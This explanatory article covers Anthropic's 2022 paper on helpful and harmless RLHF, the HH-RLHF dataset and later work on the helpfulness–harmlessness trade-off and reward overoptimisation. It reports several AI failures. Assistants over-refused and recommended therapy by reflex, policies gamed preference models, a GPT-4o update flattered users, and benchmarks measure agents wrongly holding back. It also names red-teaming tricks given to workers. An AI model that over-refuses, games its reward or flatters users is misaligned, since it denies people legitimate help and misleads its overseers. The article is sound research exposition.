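# Anthropic's 2022 paper on training a helpful and harmless assistant, and the HH-RLHF dataset

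## What did the paper set out to do, and how was the assistant trained?

"Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback" is a paper that Yuntao Bai and 30 co-authors at the AI company Anthropic published in April 2022. It describes how they turned a large language model, which on its own only continues text, into a chat assistant that helps with requests and avoids doing harm. They trained the model using the choices people made between pairs of its responses while chatting with it. Anthropic also began releasing those choices as a dataset, now called HH-RLHF.

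In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a person first sees two responses to the same prompt and picks one. Many of these comparisons are used to train a separate language model, called the preference model or, in other papers, the reward model, to give higher scores to the responses people would pick. In the reinforcement learning stage, the assistant writes responses, the preference model scores them, and training makes high-scoring responses more likely. Researchers call the model being trained in this last stage the policy. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, notes that people now use the term RLHF for several overlapping approaches, and he treats it as one member of a larger family that includes methods with no separate preference model. Bai and colleagues used the term in the narrower sense described here.

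### Where the aim and the method came from

Little of the training method was new in 2022. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, trace RLHF back to work on simulated robots and Atari games. Bai and colleagues followed the version in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, by Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), who worked at OpenAI and applied it to summaries of Reddit posts. They collected about 65,000 comparisons between summaries, trained a reward model on them, and then trained a summariser to score well on the reward model. People preferred its summaries to the Reddit posters' own 61% of the time, compared with 43% for a model ten times as large that was trained only to imitate human summaries.

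In an earlier Anthropic paper, *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment*, Askell, Bai and colleagues (2021) proposed aiming for a general assistant rather than a model for one narrow task such as summarising. They called an AI aligned if it is helpful, honest and harmless. A helpful assistant makes a clear, concise attempt at the task and asks for details when it needs them. An honest one gives accurate information and expresses the right amount of uncertainty, including about its own abilities. A harmless one is not offensive or discriminatory and politely refuses to aid in dangerous acts. Askell and colleagues conceded that these criteria are somewhat subjective, and that helpfulness to a user conflicts with harmlessness to others whenever the user wants help with something harmful. They argued for trying anyway, since general-purpose models now existed and researchers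 no longer had an excuse for studying alignment only on toy problems.

Askell and colleagues had tested how much a simple, improvised prompt could achieve, and had studied how well preference models learn, as groundwork for reinforcement learning. Bai and colleagues called that work "step zero" and their own "step one". They wanted to find simple techniques that could align models as capable as those of the day. They asked whether training can make a model more helpful and harmless, and deliberately left aside the harder question of what those words ought to mean for a deployed product. They suggested that an independent organisation with ethical, legal and cultural expertise might one day build datasets to answer it.

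The closest contemporary project was InstructGPT, the OpenAI model that Ouyang and colleagues had presented a month earlier. The two projects used broadly the same method and shared people, including Amanda Askell, who is an author on both papers. They differed in how they handled harm. When a request was potentially harmful, Ouyang and colleagues prioritized helpfulness to the user during training, and asked their labellers to put truthfulness and harmlessness first only in the final evaluation. Training for both would have required design decisions that they left to future work. Bai and colleagues collected a separate harmlessness dataset and trained on it.

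The training methods also differed. InstructGPT was first trained to imitate labellers' responses to some 13,000 prompts. Bai and colleagues had no such demonstrations and started from a model trained to act as though it had been given a prompt, using a technique explained below. InstructGPT's reward models all had 6 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), partly because training at 175 billion could be unstable, whereas Anthropic's preference models had up to 52 billion. InstructGPT's prompts came mainly from customers who typed instructions into OpenAI's test interface, while Anthropic paid people to hold conversations.

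### How the workers produced the comparisons

Workers wrote messages to the model in a chat window. The model gave two responses to each message, and the worker chose one on a scale that also recorded how strong the preference was. The chosen response became part of the conversation, and the worker then wrote the next message. A typical conversation yielded about four comparisons. Bai and colleagues discarded comparisons with the weakest available preference and gave the rest equal weight in training, regardless of how strong the preference was.

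There were two versions of the task. For helpfulness, workers asked for advice or for help with any text-based task, and chose the more helpful and honest response. For harmlessness, they did red-teaming, which means deliberately trying to get a model to produce harmful responses, and chose the *more harmful* response. *Constitutional AI*, an Anthropic paper from December 2022, describes the workers as labelling the response that was "more helpful or harmless". This matches how the data are used in training, where the response that the red-teamer passed over counts as the better one. Each conversation continued from the chosen response, so helpfulness chats tended to improve and red-teaming chats to deteriorate. Bai and colleagues had red-teamers choose the more harmful response so that they could trick the model fully, but came to think that this had made it harder to train a model that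 was both helpful and harmless.

In its red-teaming instructions, Anthropic asked workers to make the assistant say "obnoxious, offensive, and harmful" things. It later messaged regular workers with suggested tricks, such as thanking the model for yesterday's advice on robbing a bank and asking for a few more tips. It also said they could count confident factual errors as harmful, so "harmful" in this dataset covers more than danger and insult.

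Beyond such hints, workers relied on their own idea of what "helpful" and "harmful" mean. The researchers hoped that variety and the wisdom of the crowd would make the data as useful as a smaller, more carefully checked dataset. They did not collect a separate dataset for honesty. Workers read that "lying isn't helpful" and saw examples of invented statistics and web links, but the researchers did not expect them to do much fact-checking. Workers often preferred responses with links that did not work.

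Anthropic recruited most of the workers through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small paid tasks, choosing people in the United States with the site's "master" qualification. Others came from the freelancing site Upwork. Early on, roughly 20 workers produced about 80% of the data. The researchers read these workers' conversations and kept on those whose writing was sophisticated and varied. They conjectured that people who write well and raise interesting topics also judge well, so they did not select workers by how well their choices agreed with anyone else's. Ouyang and colleagues, by contrast, used a screening test to choose about 40 contractors who were sensitive to different groups' preferences and good at spotting harmful output.

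The regular group grew to around 30 workers, about half from Upwork and the rest from Mechanical Turk. The Mechanical Turk workers supplied 80 to 85% of the group's weekly comparisons because they took on more work and were paid by the task, which rewards speed. A larger pool of occasional workers mainly did red-teaming, so the two datasets come from slightly different mixes of people.

An anonymous survey gives some idea of who the workers were. Of 115 occasional workers who answered, 94 were white, 10 were Black and one was Hispanic; 60 were women, and 74 had a college degree or more. Among 28 regular workers, 19 were white, one was Black and one was Hispanic; 13 were women, 20 had at least a college degree, and 25 were under 45. These figures matter more here than they would in a project with detailed rules, because the workers relied on their own intuitions. The figures don't show how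 many comparisons each person made. Output was uneven at the start, so the tastes of a few prolific workers may have influenced the data more than the demographics suggest.

### Three tranches of data

The model on the other side of the chat changed as the project went on, and Bai and colleagues sorted the data accordingly.

| Tranche | What wrote the responses | Helpfulness comparisons | Red-teaming comparisons |
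|---|---|---|---|
| Base | The 52-billion-parameter starting model | 44,000 | 42,000 |
| Rejection sampling | The same model, with a preference model choosing what to show | 52,000 | 2,000 |
| Online | A succession of RLHF-trained models | 22,000 | none |

Rejection sampling means generating several responses and showing only the one that a preference model scores highest. The researchers usually generated 16 and scored them with a preference model trained on the base tranche. This let them show workers better responses without training a new assistant. For the online tranche, they trained new models about once a week, for some five weeks, on all the comparisons collected so far. They put these models into the chat window, often several at once, so that workers would choose between responses of steadily higher quality. They call this loop iterated online RLHF.

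Most of the paper's experiments use only the base and rejection-sampling tranches, which the authors call the static data, because the online collection was still running. In total, the dataset has 118,000 comparisons for helpfulness and 44,000 for harmlessness. Nearly all the red-teaming data compare responses from the weakest model in the table, so workers had tens of thousands of chances to choose the better of two good answers to an ordinary request, but very few to choose between good answers to a harmful one.

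### From comparisons to an assistant

Bai and colleagues trained their models at seven sizes, from 13 million to 52 billion parameters, each roughly four times the size of the one before. This let them see which effects depend on scale. All seven had first learned to predict text, mostly from web pages and books.

The starting point for the assistant was a prompt. Askell and colleagues had written 14 fictional conversations, about 4,600 words in all, between a person and a polite, accurate assistant. A large model that reads them before a chat will carry on in the same manner. But the prompt takes up room in the model's limited context and costs computation every time, so they devised context distillation, which fine-tunes a model to behave as if the prompt were always there. One runs the original model with the prompt in front of a large body of other text and records its predictions for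 each next token (a word or piece of a word). Then one trains a copy, without the prompt, to make the same predictions. The training minimises the KL divergence between the two, a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another:

L(θ) = KL( p₀(X | C) ‖ p_θ(X) )

where C is the prompt, X the other text, p₀ the original model and p_θ the copy. Bai and colleagues used ordinary pretraining text for half of X and, for the other half, questions and answers from the Stack Exchange forums laid out as dialogues. None of the 14 conversations shows the assistant refusing a harmful request, so whatever the final model learned about refusing did not come from examples in the prompt.

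Before training the preference models on the workers' choices, Anthropic pretrained them on comparisons from the internet. Human comparisons are expensive, but the internet has many free ones, such as a Stack Exchange answer with more votes than another, a Reddit comment that readers liked better, or a Wikipedia passage before and after someone reverted vandalism. Askell and colleagues had found that pretraining on millions of such pairs lets a large preference model learn more from a small human dataset, even when the two have little subject matter in common. Pretraining worked better when they split each pair into two yes-or-no judgements, "this text is good" and "that text is bad", instead of ranking the texts. With only 500 human pairs to fine-tune on, this added about 5 percentage points of accuracy. They suggested that ranking worked less well because a model that has learned Reddit's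 ranking of texts has to unlearn it before it can learn a different one.

Fine-tuning on the workers' comparisons came next. The preference model reads the whole conversation up to the end of a response and outputs a single number, r. For each comparison the training minimises

log(1 + e^(r_bad − r_good))

which is close to zero when the better response is already far ahead and grows steadily as the worse one pulls ahead. The model passes over the data only once, to keep it from memorising them.

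Reinforcement learning then needs prompts but no further human labels. Bai and colleagues took 137,000 prompts from the static data and had a language model write another 369,000 after showing it about ten good human queries. For each prompt, which could be a conversation of several turns, the policy wrote one response, and the preference model's score for it served as the reward. Proximal policy optimisation (PPO) then updated the policy in small steps to make well-rewarded responses more probable. *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (2017) explains that PPO keeps the steps small by clipping, which means an update gains nothing from changing the probability of a choice by more than a set fraction. Bai and colleagues set that fraction to 20%.

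### What a score means

A preference model's score has no meaning by itself. Only the gap between two scores does, and it converts into a predicted probability that people will prefer response A to response B:

P(A > B) = 1 / (1 + e^(r_B − r_A))

*B-Pref* (2021), a benchmark paper on learning from preferences, identifies this as the Bradley–Terry model, a standard statistical account of paired contests. If A scores 1 point more than B, the formula puts A's chance of winning at 1 / (1 + e^(−1)), or 73%. With a gap of 2 the chance is 88%, and with no gap it is 50%. The second point therefore raises A's win rate less than the first, though each point multiplies A's odds by the same factor, about 2.7.

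To compare models, the researchers had workers chat with two at once and counted how often they preferred each one's responses. They converted these win rates into Elo scores, the rating system used in chess, in which a 100-point lead means winning about 64% of the time. Preference-model scores use the same scale in different units. One point equals about 174 Elo points, so the preference model's predictions can be compared with people's actual choices.

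The full reward in training had one more term:

r_total = r_PM − λ · KL(policy ‖ initial policy)

Here r_PM is the preference model's score, and the KL divergence measures how far the policy's responses have moved from those of the initial model. Bai and colleagues saw "no good reason" other than precedent to use the raw score in the reward. They thought that penalising bad responses more heavily might do more to improve the model's worst behaviour.

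The KL penalty also came from earlier work. Stiennon and colleagues used it to keep the policy from collapsing into one way of answering, and to keep responses similar to those the reward model was trained on, where its scores are most likely to be right. It can hardly have done either in Anthropic's set-up, because the researchers set λ to 0.001 and the KL divergence usually stayed below 100, which kept the penalty below 0.1. A preference model score difference of 0.1 equals about 17 Elo points, or the difference between a 50% and a 52.5% win rate. The researchers thought the penalty might be completely unnecessary. PPO's clipping limits how far the policy moves in each update but not how far it moves in total, so the policy was nearly free to produce whatever responses the preference model scored highest.

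## What did harmlessness cost, and how did later training respond?

Bai and colleagues measured the conflict between helpfulness and harmlessness in the preference models before any reinforcement learning. They trained each model on 42,000 comparisons, the size of their full base red-teaming dataset, and varied the share of harmlessness data from 0% to 100% in steps of 10%. A model trained on only one kind of data scored far below chance on the other.

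A model that had learned nothing about harm would pick the less harmful answer about half the time. To score well below half, it must consistently prefer the more harmful one. When a red-teamer asks for help with a burglary, the more useful answer is usually the more harmful one, so a model that has learned to reward useful answers keeps picking it. A model trained only on red-teaming data makes the opposite mistake and favours the more guarded answer to an ordinary question.

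*Llama 2* (2023), Meta's paper on its openly released chat models, reports a test of a public reward model, SteamSHP-XL, on Anthropic's data. The model picked the preferred response in 66.8% of the helpfulness comparisons. It did so in only 34.2% of the harmlessness comparisons, so reversing all its choices there would have given the right answer about 66% of the time.

Preference models trained on a mixture learned both lessons. Bai and colleagues thought that such a model may first work out what kind of request it has in front of it and then score the response by the matching standard. Larger models did this better and depended less on the exact mixture. The researchers also kept the data fixed and gave the harmlessness part of the training loss a weight, w:

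L_total = L_helpfulness + w · L_harmlessness

Raising w from 1 to 10 lowered accuracy on helpfulness by 7.4 points for the 13-million-parameter model, but by only 1.5 points for the 52-billion-parameter model. When the researchers mixed in comparisons between summaries, large preference models did as well on both tasks as models trained on one, so learning two things at once was not in itself the problem.

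### Why early assistants recommended therapy

Earlier in the project, many of the RLHF-trained assistants gave the same exaggerated responses to even slightly sensitive prompts. They recommended therapy or professional help whenever a user expressed any displeasure. To find out why, Bai and colleagues compared an assistant's scores with those of the responses in the workers' data. The assistant had reached the upper tail of that data's range on red-teaming prompts but was still well inside the range on helpfulness prompts. They concluded that they had over-optimised harmlessness and under-optimised helpfulness.

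Refusing is easy to learn, because the assistant only has to recognise a harmful request and reply with something like "I can't answer that", which already scores close to the top. A better response would explain why the request is harmful and perhaps try to talk the user out of it. Bai and colleagues called an assistant that does this a "hostage negotiator", but their model had almost no chance to learn how from the data. Because red-teamers had steered each conversation towards harm, the model could learn from the comparisons after the first turn what to avoid, but never what a sophisticated answer looks like.

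The researchers partly fixed the problem by using a larger share of helpfulness prompts in reinforcement learning. They suspected that this change was why their final assistant got no better during training at giving the less harmful of two responses a higher probability. They advised others to have workers choose the response that moves the conversation in a better direction. This can be difficult for workers, some of whom got confused in early trials when they had to provoke harmful behaviour and then choose the least harmful response.

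Better data would not remove all of the conflict between helpfulness and harmlessness. A full answer to someone who wants to hurt a third party helps the user and harms somebody else, however one labels it. Workers who judged only helpfulness preferred assistants trained only for helpfulness, and red-teamers found those assistants much easier to exploit. Bai and colleagues expected some real tension to remain, with caution slightly reducing performance "on the margin".

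The habit of recommending therapy came from the data and the balance of training, since a proper answer to a user grumbling about a bad day would have been just as harmless. The below-chance scores probably came partly from these same problems and partly from a real conflict between helpfulness and harmlessness. If the red-teaming comparisons had included more refusals with useful explanations, a model trained on helpfulness would probably have picked some of them.

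### What happened to other abilities

Researchers also worried that alignment training would make models worse at ordinary tasks, a loss called an alignment tax. Bai and colleagues tested their models on question answering, common sense, trivia and story completion. Small models got worse, sometimes severely. The 13- and 52-billion-parameter models improved on every zero-shot test (one with no worked examples in the prompt) except the trivia benchmark TriviaQA, and did about as well as before when given examples. The comparison was somewhat unfair to the small models because nearly all the human feedback concerned responses written by 52-billion-parameter models.

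The researchers also applied the same RLHF training to models fine-tuned on Python code. The feedback contained hardly any programming, yet the larger models got modestly better at writing functions from a description. Giving the original code model a prompt with a couple of coding examples worked slightly better still. This suggests that RLHF made the models more likely to follow instructions but taught them little about programming.

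Bai and colleagues also tried to detect harmful prompts by measuring how far a model's activations on a prompt lie from those on helpfulness prompts. The best detector reached an AUROC of about 0.85, meaning that it ranked a random harmful prompt as more unusual than a random helpful one about 85% of the time. Adding ten harmful examples raised the AUROC to 0.94.

### Replacing the human harmlessness labels

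Eight months later, in *Constitutional AI*, Anthropic kept the human labels for helpfulness but replaced those for harmlessness with labels from a language model. The researchers wanted an assistant that still refuses to help with unethical requests but always engages and explains why. They blamed the earlier assistant's evasiveness mainly on workers rewarding evasive responses, and thought asking workers to choose the more harmful response may have contributed.

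The method has two stages. In the first, an assistant trained only for helpfulness answers a red-teaming prompt. The researchers instruct it to criticise its answer according to one of 16 written principles, picked at random, and then to rewrite it. They repeat this four times and fine-tune a pretrained model on the rewritten answers.

In the second stage, the fine-tuned model writes two responses to a harmful prompt. A separate language model receives both as a multiple-choice question, along with a principle such as choosing what "a wise, ethical, polite and friendly person" would say. The probabilities it assigns to the two options become the label for that comparison. Anthropic combined about 183,000 of these comparisons with 135,000 human comparisons about helpfulness, and used them to train a preference model and an assistant as before.

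For comparison, the researchers trained new helpful-and-harmless assistants on the earlier human labels. Workers judged the constitutional assistants less harmful at a given level of helpfulness. However, the researchers had told these workers to prefer the less evasive of two equally harmless responses, and the people who produced the earlier labels had no such instruction. The workers therefore judged the assistants trained on human feedback by a standard those assistants had not been trained to meet. The harmlessness ratings of those assistants even fell late in training, probably because they became more evasive. The experiment shows that AI labels can produce a harmless assistant that is rarely evasive, but it doesn't show whether new human labels, collected under the new instruction, would have done as well.

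Too much training on AI feedback also made the assistants harsh towards users or led them to add boilerplate such as "you are valid, valued, and cared for" to most responses to red-teaming. The boilerplate scored well, as recommendations of therapy had. Rewriting the principles to discourage accusatory responses seemed to help.

### Separate scores for separate goals

For *Llama 2*, Meta kept human labels for both helpfulness and harmlessness. Its annotators wrote prompts meant to provoke unsafe behaviour and then chose the safest response, whereas Anthropic's had chosen the more harmful one. Under Meta's guidelines, a good answer should deal with any immediate danger, explain the risks and then give further information if possible.

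Meta's researchers also trained separate reward models for safety and helpfulness, because they thought the conflict between the two might confuse a single model. Reinforcement learning used the safety score if a prompt was tagged as risky or the response scored below 0.15 for safety, and the helpfulness score otherwise. A response to an ordinary question therefore gained nothing from extra caution once it had passed the threshold. On Meta's safety test, the safety model was right 64.5% of the time and the helpfulness model 62.8%, so specialising helped little there. The gap was wider on the helpfulness test, where the helpfulness model was right 63.2% of the time and the safety model 56.2%.

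To test how safety training affected helpfulness, the researchers held the helpfulness data at about 900,000 examples and increased the safety data from zero to about 100,000. Safety scores rose sharply and the average helpfulness score stayed flat, which the researchers suspected was because they already had enough helpfulness data. But the average didn't capture over-refusal, which means declining harmless requests because they resemble harmful ones. Even with all the safety data, the model wrongly refused only about 0.05% of ordinary prompts. It refused far more often on 210 borderline prompts, such as a request for a recipe for a sweet called Christmas Crack, and that rate rose as the researchers added safety data.

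Dai, Pan and colleagues (2023), in *Safe RLHF*, treated harmlessness as a limit to respect. Their workers ranked each pair of responses twice, once for helpfulness and once for harmlessness, and also marked each response as safe or unsafe. The workers agreed with one another 69% of the time on helpfulness and 67% on safety, compared with 62% when they gave a single overall preference. The researchers trained a reward model, R, on the helpfulness rankings and a cost model, C, on the safety data, with C above zero for harmful responses. The assistant then had to

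maximise the average of R, subject to (average of C) + d ≤ 0

where d sets how strict the limit is. In practice, training maximises the average reward minus μ times the left-hand side of the constraint. The multiplier μ rises while the assistant breaks the limit and falls once it complies, so the pressure to be harmless eases when the assistant is safe enough.

Dai and colleagues compared this adjustable weight with seven fixed weights between 0.01 and 100. Very high and very low fixed weights improved either helpfulness or harmlessness but worsened the other, and the middle weights still did worse than the adjustable one. Over three rounds of training, harmful responses from a 7-billion-parameter model fell from 53.08% to 2.45% on the researchers' own test prompts, while its helpfulness rating from human judges rose by 364 Elo points. The starting model had very little safety training, which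 left a lot of room to improve both. The limit applies only to average harmfulness, so a model can meet it and still give a few very harmful responses if many others are safe. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) lists later methods that address this, including one that replaces the average with a high-confidence guarantee.

### Judging the answer instead of the request

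Even with these methods, companies still had to decide how a model should respond when a request could be innocent or dangerous. Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025), in *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, describe how OpenAI changed its approach for GPT-5. Its earlier model o3 had learned to decide from the request whether to comply or refuse. It gave full details when asked in neutral technical language how to set off a pyrotechnic charge from a distance, but refused when asked for the same information more bluntly. GPT-5 withheld the details even when the wording was neutral, but pointed to safety standards and offered to draft a checklist of questions for suppliers.

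In the new training, one model scores how safe a response is, s, and another how helpful it is, h, both from 0 to 1. The reward is their product:

r = h · s

For example, a dangerous answer that scores 1 for helpfulness and 0 for safety would get a reward of 0. A bare refusal that scores 0.1 for helpfulness and 1 for safety would get 0.1, while a refusal that offers useful alternatives might get 0.6, because the helpfulness score explicitly counts such alternatives and well-reasoned refusals. A bare refusal therefore no longer scores near the top, which removes the incentive behind the therapy problem.

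OpenAI tested the idea by training two otherwise matched models, one to refuse and one with the new reward. Human reviewers rated 90% of the new model's responses safe, against 87% for the other. They found the new model more helpful in 53% of comparisons and less helpful in 30%, with the rest tied. In automated grading of responses to malicious requests, the new model also scored more than one point higher on a four-point helpfulness scale. Part of that gain follows from the scale, which gives a bare refusal the lowest mark and a useful alternative the second highest. The new model was slightly less safe on malicious requests about illegal activity, though the researchers thought these extra failures were probably less severe.

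Other developers have moved in the same direction. Yuan and colleagues cite Anthropic's February 2025 report on Claude 3.7 Sonnet, in which Anthropic describes preferring more helpful responses that also follow its policies. *ALTSTEER* (2026) describes growing research on training models to give explanations and safer alternatives instead of just refusing.

### Where the trade-off stood in 2026

Models released since 2022 differ enormously in how they handle it. Al Hasan and Biswas (2026), in *The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff*, tested 21 openly available models on harmless prompts that look dangerous and on harmful ones. These are some of their results on one benchmark, OR-Bench:

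| Model | Harmless prompts refused | Harmful prompts answered unsafely |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 0.80% | 0.16% |
| Llama-3-8B | 11.12% | 0.30% |
| DeepSeek-R1-7B | 0.26% | 29.71% |
| Airavata-7B | 40.70% | 11.70% |

Across all 21 models, the two rates had almost no correlation (r = −0.03). Airavata refused many requests and was still unsafe, while Qwen did well on both measures. So a high refusal rate is poor evidence of safety, and some models could improve on one measure without getting worse on the other. This doesn't rule out a trade-off, because the models differ in ability and training data. A developer who makes a particular model more cautious may still see it refuse more harmless requests, as Meta did.

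Harder tests still show a conflict between helpfulness and harmlessness. *ROK-FORTRESS* (2026), a benchmark about national security and public safety, found no model that answered fewer than 15% of harmful requests while refusing fewer than 2% of harmless ones. Claude and GPT models rarely gave harmful help but varied more in how often they refused harmless requests. Companies now advertise lower false-refusal rates with each new model, but no shared body of evidence supports those claims for scientific work, according to *RefusalBench* (2026), which tested 19 models on biology research prompts.

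Over-refusal also affects AI agents, which carry out tasks as well as answer questions. In *SteerBench-Work* (2026), models had to decide whether an action should go ahead or wait. They held back 28.1% of the time when they should have gone ahead, and went ahead only 1.0% of the time when they should have waited. Many of the benchmark's cases are designed to elicit excessive caution, so the 28.1% figure probably overstates how often models hold back wrongly in everyday work. A more capable model did not necessarily do better. GPT-5.4 wrongly held back in 15 of 56 cases, while the smaller GPT-5.4-mini did so in 7.

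## How far can the preference model's score be trusted?

The assistants that recommended therapy to every unhappy user earned high scores for it. The method works only as long as people prefer the responses that score highly. Bai and colleagues found that the score was reliable for responses like those in the workers' data, but less reliable for the high-scoring responses that training is meant to produce.

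### Accuracy and calibration

A preference model's accuracy is the share of held-out comparisons in which it gives the higher score to the response the worker preferred. For models trained only on helpfulness data, Bai and colleagues found that accuracy roughly followed

accuracy ≈ 0.72 + 0.007 · log(P / 10¹¹) + 0.015 · log(D / 80,000)

where P is the number of parameters and D the number of comparisons. Assuming natural logarithms, doubling the data adds about 1.0 percentage point and doubling the model's size about 0.5. The largest model has 4,000 times as many parameters as the smallest, and by this formula that buys about 6 points. The formula doesn't carry over to other data. On the summary comparisons from Stiennon and colleagues, accuracy changed sharply somewhere between a few hundred million and a few billion parameters. Bai and colleagues thought this might be because a 6-billion-parameter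 model had written the summaries.

The 72% accuracy partly reflects how many pairs of responses are nearly equal in quality. For those pairs, a good preference model should predict close to even odds. Calibration, the match between predicted probabilities and actual frequencies, is what matters for reinforcement learning. Models trained only on helpfulness data were almost perfectly calibrated. Those trained on both helpfulness and harmlessness data were slightly under-confident, meaning people agreed with them a little more often than their scores implied.

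The preference model was less accurate on pairs in which both responses scored highly. Good responses are harder to tell apart, their scores lie closer together, and the training data contained fewer of them. Reinforcement learning moves the policy towards these responses, so the researchers expected diminishing returns from training it further.

Anthropic also tested the preference models on comparisons it had written earlier to test for helpful, honest and harmless choices. The best model chose correctly 86% of the time, compared with a mean human score of 75% reported by another research group. But in all three cases where it was confidently wrong, it had favoured a polished, misleading answer over an admission of ignorance. In the worst case, a user asked how US presidential elections work, and the model strongly preferred a fluent explanation of the Electoral College to a response in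 which the assistant said it didn't know and suggested Google. The explanation gave the number of electors as 270, but there are 538, and 270 is the number needed to win.

Anthropic's researchers wrote that response themselves, whereas the preference models were trained only on text from language models, which may be why the models overrated it. Even so, a policy that learned to write this way would have received high rewards.

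### Judging a policy with a second preference model

The most direct check is to have workers compare versions of the assistant saved at different points in training. That requires new human labels, so Bai and colleagues also devised a test that uses existing ones. They split the static data in half and trained a separate preference model on each half. They trained a policy against the first model, then scored it with the second, which had no influence on the training.

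The preference model used to train the policy and a second preference model gave similar scores until the policy had trained on about 150,000 samples. After that, the first model gave higher scores than the second, a sign that the policy was exploiting the first model's peculiarities. Larger preference models were more robust. Policies trained against small ones eventually received low scores from the 52-billion-parameter model.

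The test can't detect errors that both preference models share. The two halves of the data came from the same workers, so if those workers tended to reward made-up claims stated confidently, both models would learn to reward them too, and their scores would still agree. The 150,000-sample mark is therefore an optimistic estimate of how long the score stays reliable during training.

### Why reward grew with the square root of the KL divergence

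For much of training in these experiments, the preference model's score rose almost linearly with the square root of the KL divergence between the policy and its starting point.

They explained it with a short argument about small changes. Suppose training changes the probability of each response y from π₀(y) to π₀(y) + δ(y). The average reward then changes by

Δr = Σ δ(y) · r(y)

so making every δ twice as large doubles the gain. For small changes, the KL divergence is approximately

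KL ≈ ½ · Σ δ(y)² / π₀(y)

so making every δ twice as large quadruples it. It has no first-order term because the probabilities must still add up to 1, which means the δs add up to zero. If the reward doubles whenever the KL divergence quadruples, the reward is proportional to √KL. The argument would fail for a policy that had already reached a maximum of the reward, since small changes would then gain nothing to first order, but nobody had yet trained the initial policy for reward.

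Bai and colleagues took the straight line as a sign that most RLHF training makes only small changes in this sense. They suggested that while the line stays straight, training may only be making the model favour some of its existing behaviours, and that a departure from the line might mean the model is learning something new. They also made what they called a bolder guess, that the line is an upper bound on the reward a policy can reach at a given KL divergence.

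### The score rises while the true reward falls

The straight line describes the preference model's score, which can differ from what people think of the responses. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured how the two diverge. Human labels would have cost too much for the many measurements they needed, so they used a 6-billion-parameter reward model from the InstructGPT project as the "gold" standard and treated its scores as the truth. They trained smaller reward models, of 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on 100,000 comparisons labelled by the gold model. They then optimised a policy against these smaller models and tracked the policy's gold score.

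The gold score rose at first and later fell, while the smaller model's score kept climbing. With d for √KL, the gold score followed

R(d) = d · (α − β · log d) for reinforcement learning

R(d) = d · (α − β · d) for picking the best of n responses

α sets how fast the gold score rises at first, and β sets how strongly the gains reverse. In the second formula, the gold score peaks at d = α/(2β) and returns to its starting value at twice that distance. Continuing to raise the preference model's score after the gold score has peaked is called over-optimisation.

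Gao and colleagues distinguished two causes, the first of which is noise in the reward model. A policy that selects for high scores partly selects for errors that raise the score, so the true gain is smaller than predicted. Under simple assumptions about the noise, though, the true gain never turns negative, so such noise can't explain the fall. They thought the fall happened mainly because the policy leaves the range of responses the reward model learned from. If longer answers were always better in the training data, the reward model may keep rewarding length well past the point where it helps.

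In reinforcement learning, larger reward models reduced β and left α almost unchanged, so the gold score began to fall later. More comparisons also helped, though with fewer than about 2,000 the reward models learned almost nothing. A KL penalty did not improve the gold score at any given distance and had much the same effect as stopping early. This fits Anthropic's suspicion that its own tiny penalty was unnecessary, but Gao and colleagues warned that their finding about the penalty may depend on their training settings. Their experiment also does not account for labels that miss what people want, as when a worker rewards an answer that only looks right.

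Overoptimisation also occurs without a separate reward model. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains the policy directly on comparisons, and *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that the reinforcement learning formula also fits DPO and similar methods, with GPT-4's judgements used in place of the gold score. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) proposes combining several reward models, so that a policy gains less by exploiting the errors of any one.

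In *Lecture 9*, Lambert describes a similar case in a widely used product. In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that made the model endorse almost anything users told it. When a user claimed to feel like both a god and a prophet, it replied, "That's incredibly powerful." The training run had looked healthy on OpenAI's metrics, but the company withdrew the update after three days.

### When the upper bound holds

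Mroueh (2024), in *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models*, proved a version of the bound that Bai and colleagues had guessed:

gain in score ≤ √(2σ² · KL)

The bound holds if the initial policy's scores have "sub-Gaussian" tails, which roughly means that extreme scores are no more common than in a normal distribution with variance σ². If they are more common, the bound is higher and includes a term proportional to the KL divergence itself. Unlike the argument from small changes, the proof works even for a policy that has moved far from the initial one. A better training algorithm can't exceed the bound, because the bound depends only on how the initial policy's scores are distributed.

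Rejection sampling can come close to this bound. Picking the best of n responses produces a KL divergence of at most log n − (n − 1)/n. Anthropic usually generated 16 responses, for which this maximum is 1.84, and the bound then allows a gain of 1.92 standard deviations. If scores follow a normal distribution, the best of 16 is on average 1.77 standard deviations above the mean.

An extra term in Mroueh's bound for the true reward lowers the bound when the preference model overestimates responses, and increasingly so as the policy moves away from its starting point. This would explain the fall that Gao and colleagues observed. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) replaces the upper bound with an exact result for the best policy under a KL penalty. That policy's gain in score depends on the sum of the KL divergences from the new policy to the old and from the old to the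 new.

None of this says how many comparisons one needs. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, proved a limit on the true gain that includes them:

true gain ≤ σ · √(2 · min{K, log(1 + 2pM)})

K is the maximum KL divergence allowed for the policy, M is the number of comparisons, and p is the fraction of all possible responses that are relevant to a given prompt. The smaller of the two terms sets the limit. Once K exceeds the logarithm, moving the policy further stops helping, and collecting more data raises the limit very slowly. If p is 1, going from 10,000 to 100,000 comparisons raises the limit by 11%.

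Aouad and colleagues tested this on 600 to 300,000 comparisons, judged by a 70-billion-parameter reward model instead of people. For their smallest reward model, the best achievable gain followed √(log M) closely (R² = 0.992) and was far from proportional to M (0.571). A plain logarithm fitted almost as well (0.990), so the experiment supports slow growth more strongly than it supports the exact formula. The theory also assumes that whoever chooses the pairs to compare knows nothing about their quality, an assumption that Anthropic's online data collection was designed to break.

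### Collecting data where the score is weakest

Bai and colleagues attributed the preference models' unreliability at high scores to a lack of data in that range. RLHF trains a policy to produce high-scoring responses, so they used these policies to collect more data in weekly online rounds. They retrained the preference models and policies from scratch each round. RLHF also makes a model's responses less varied, so showing workers several versions of the model at once helped keep the data diverse.

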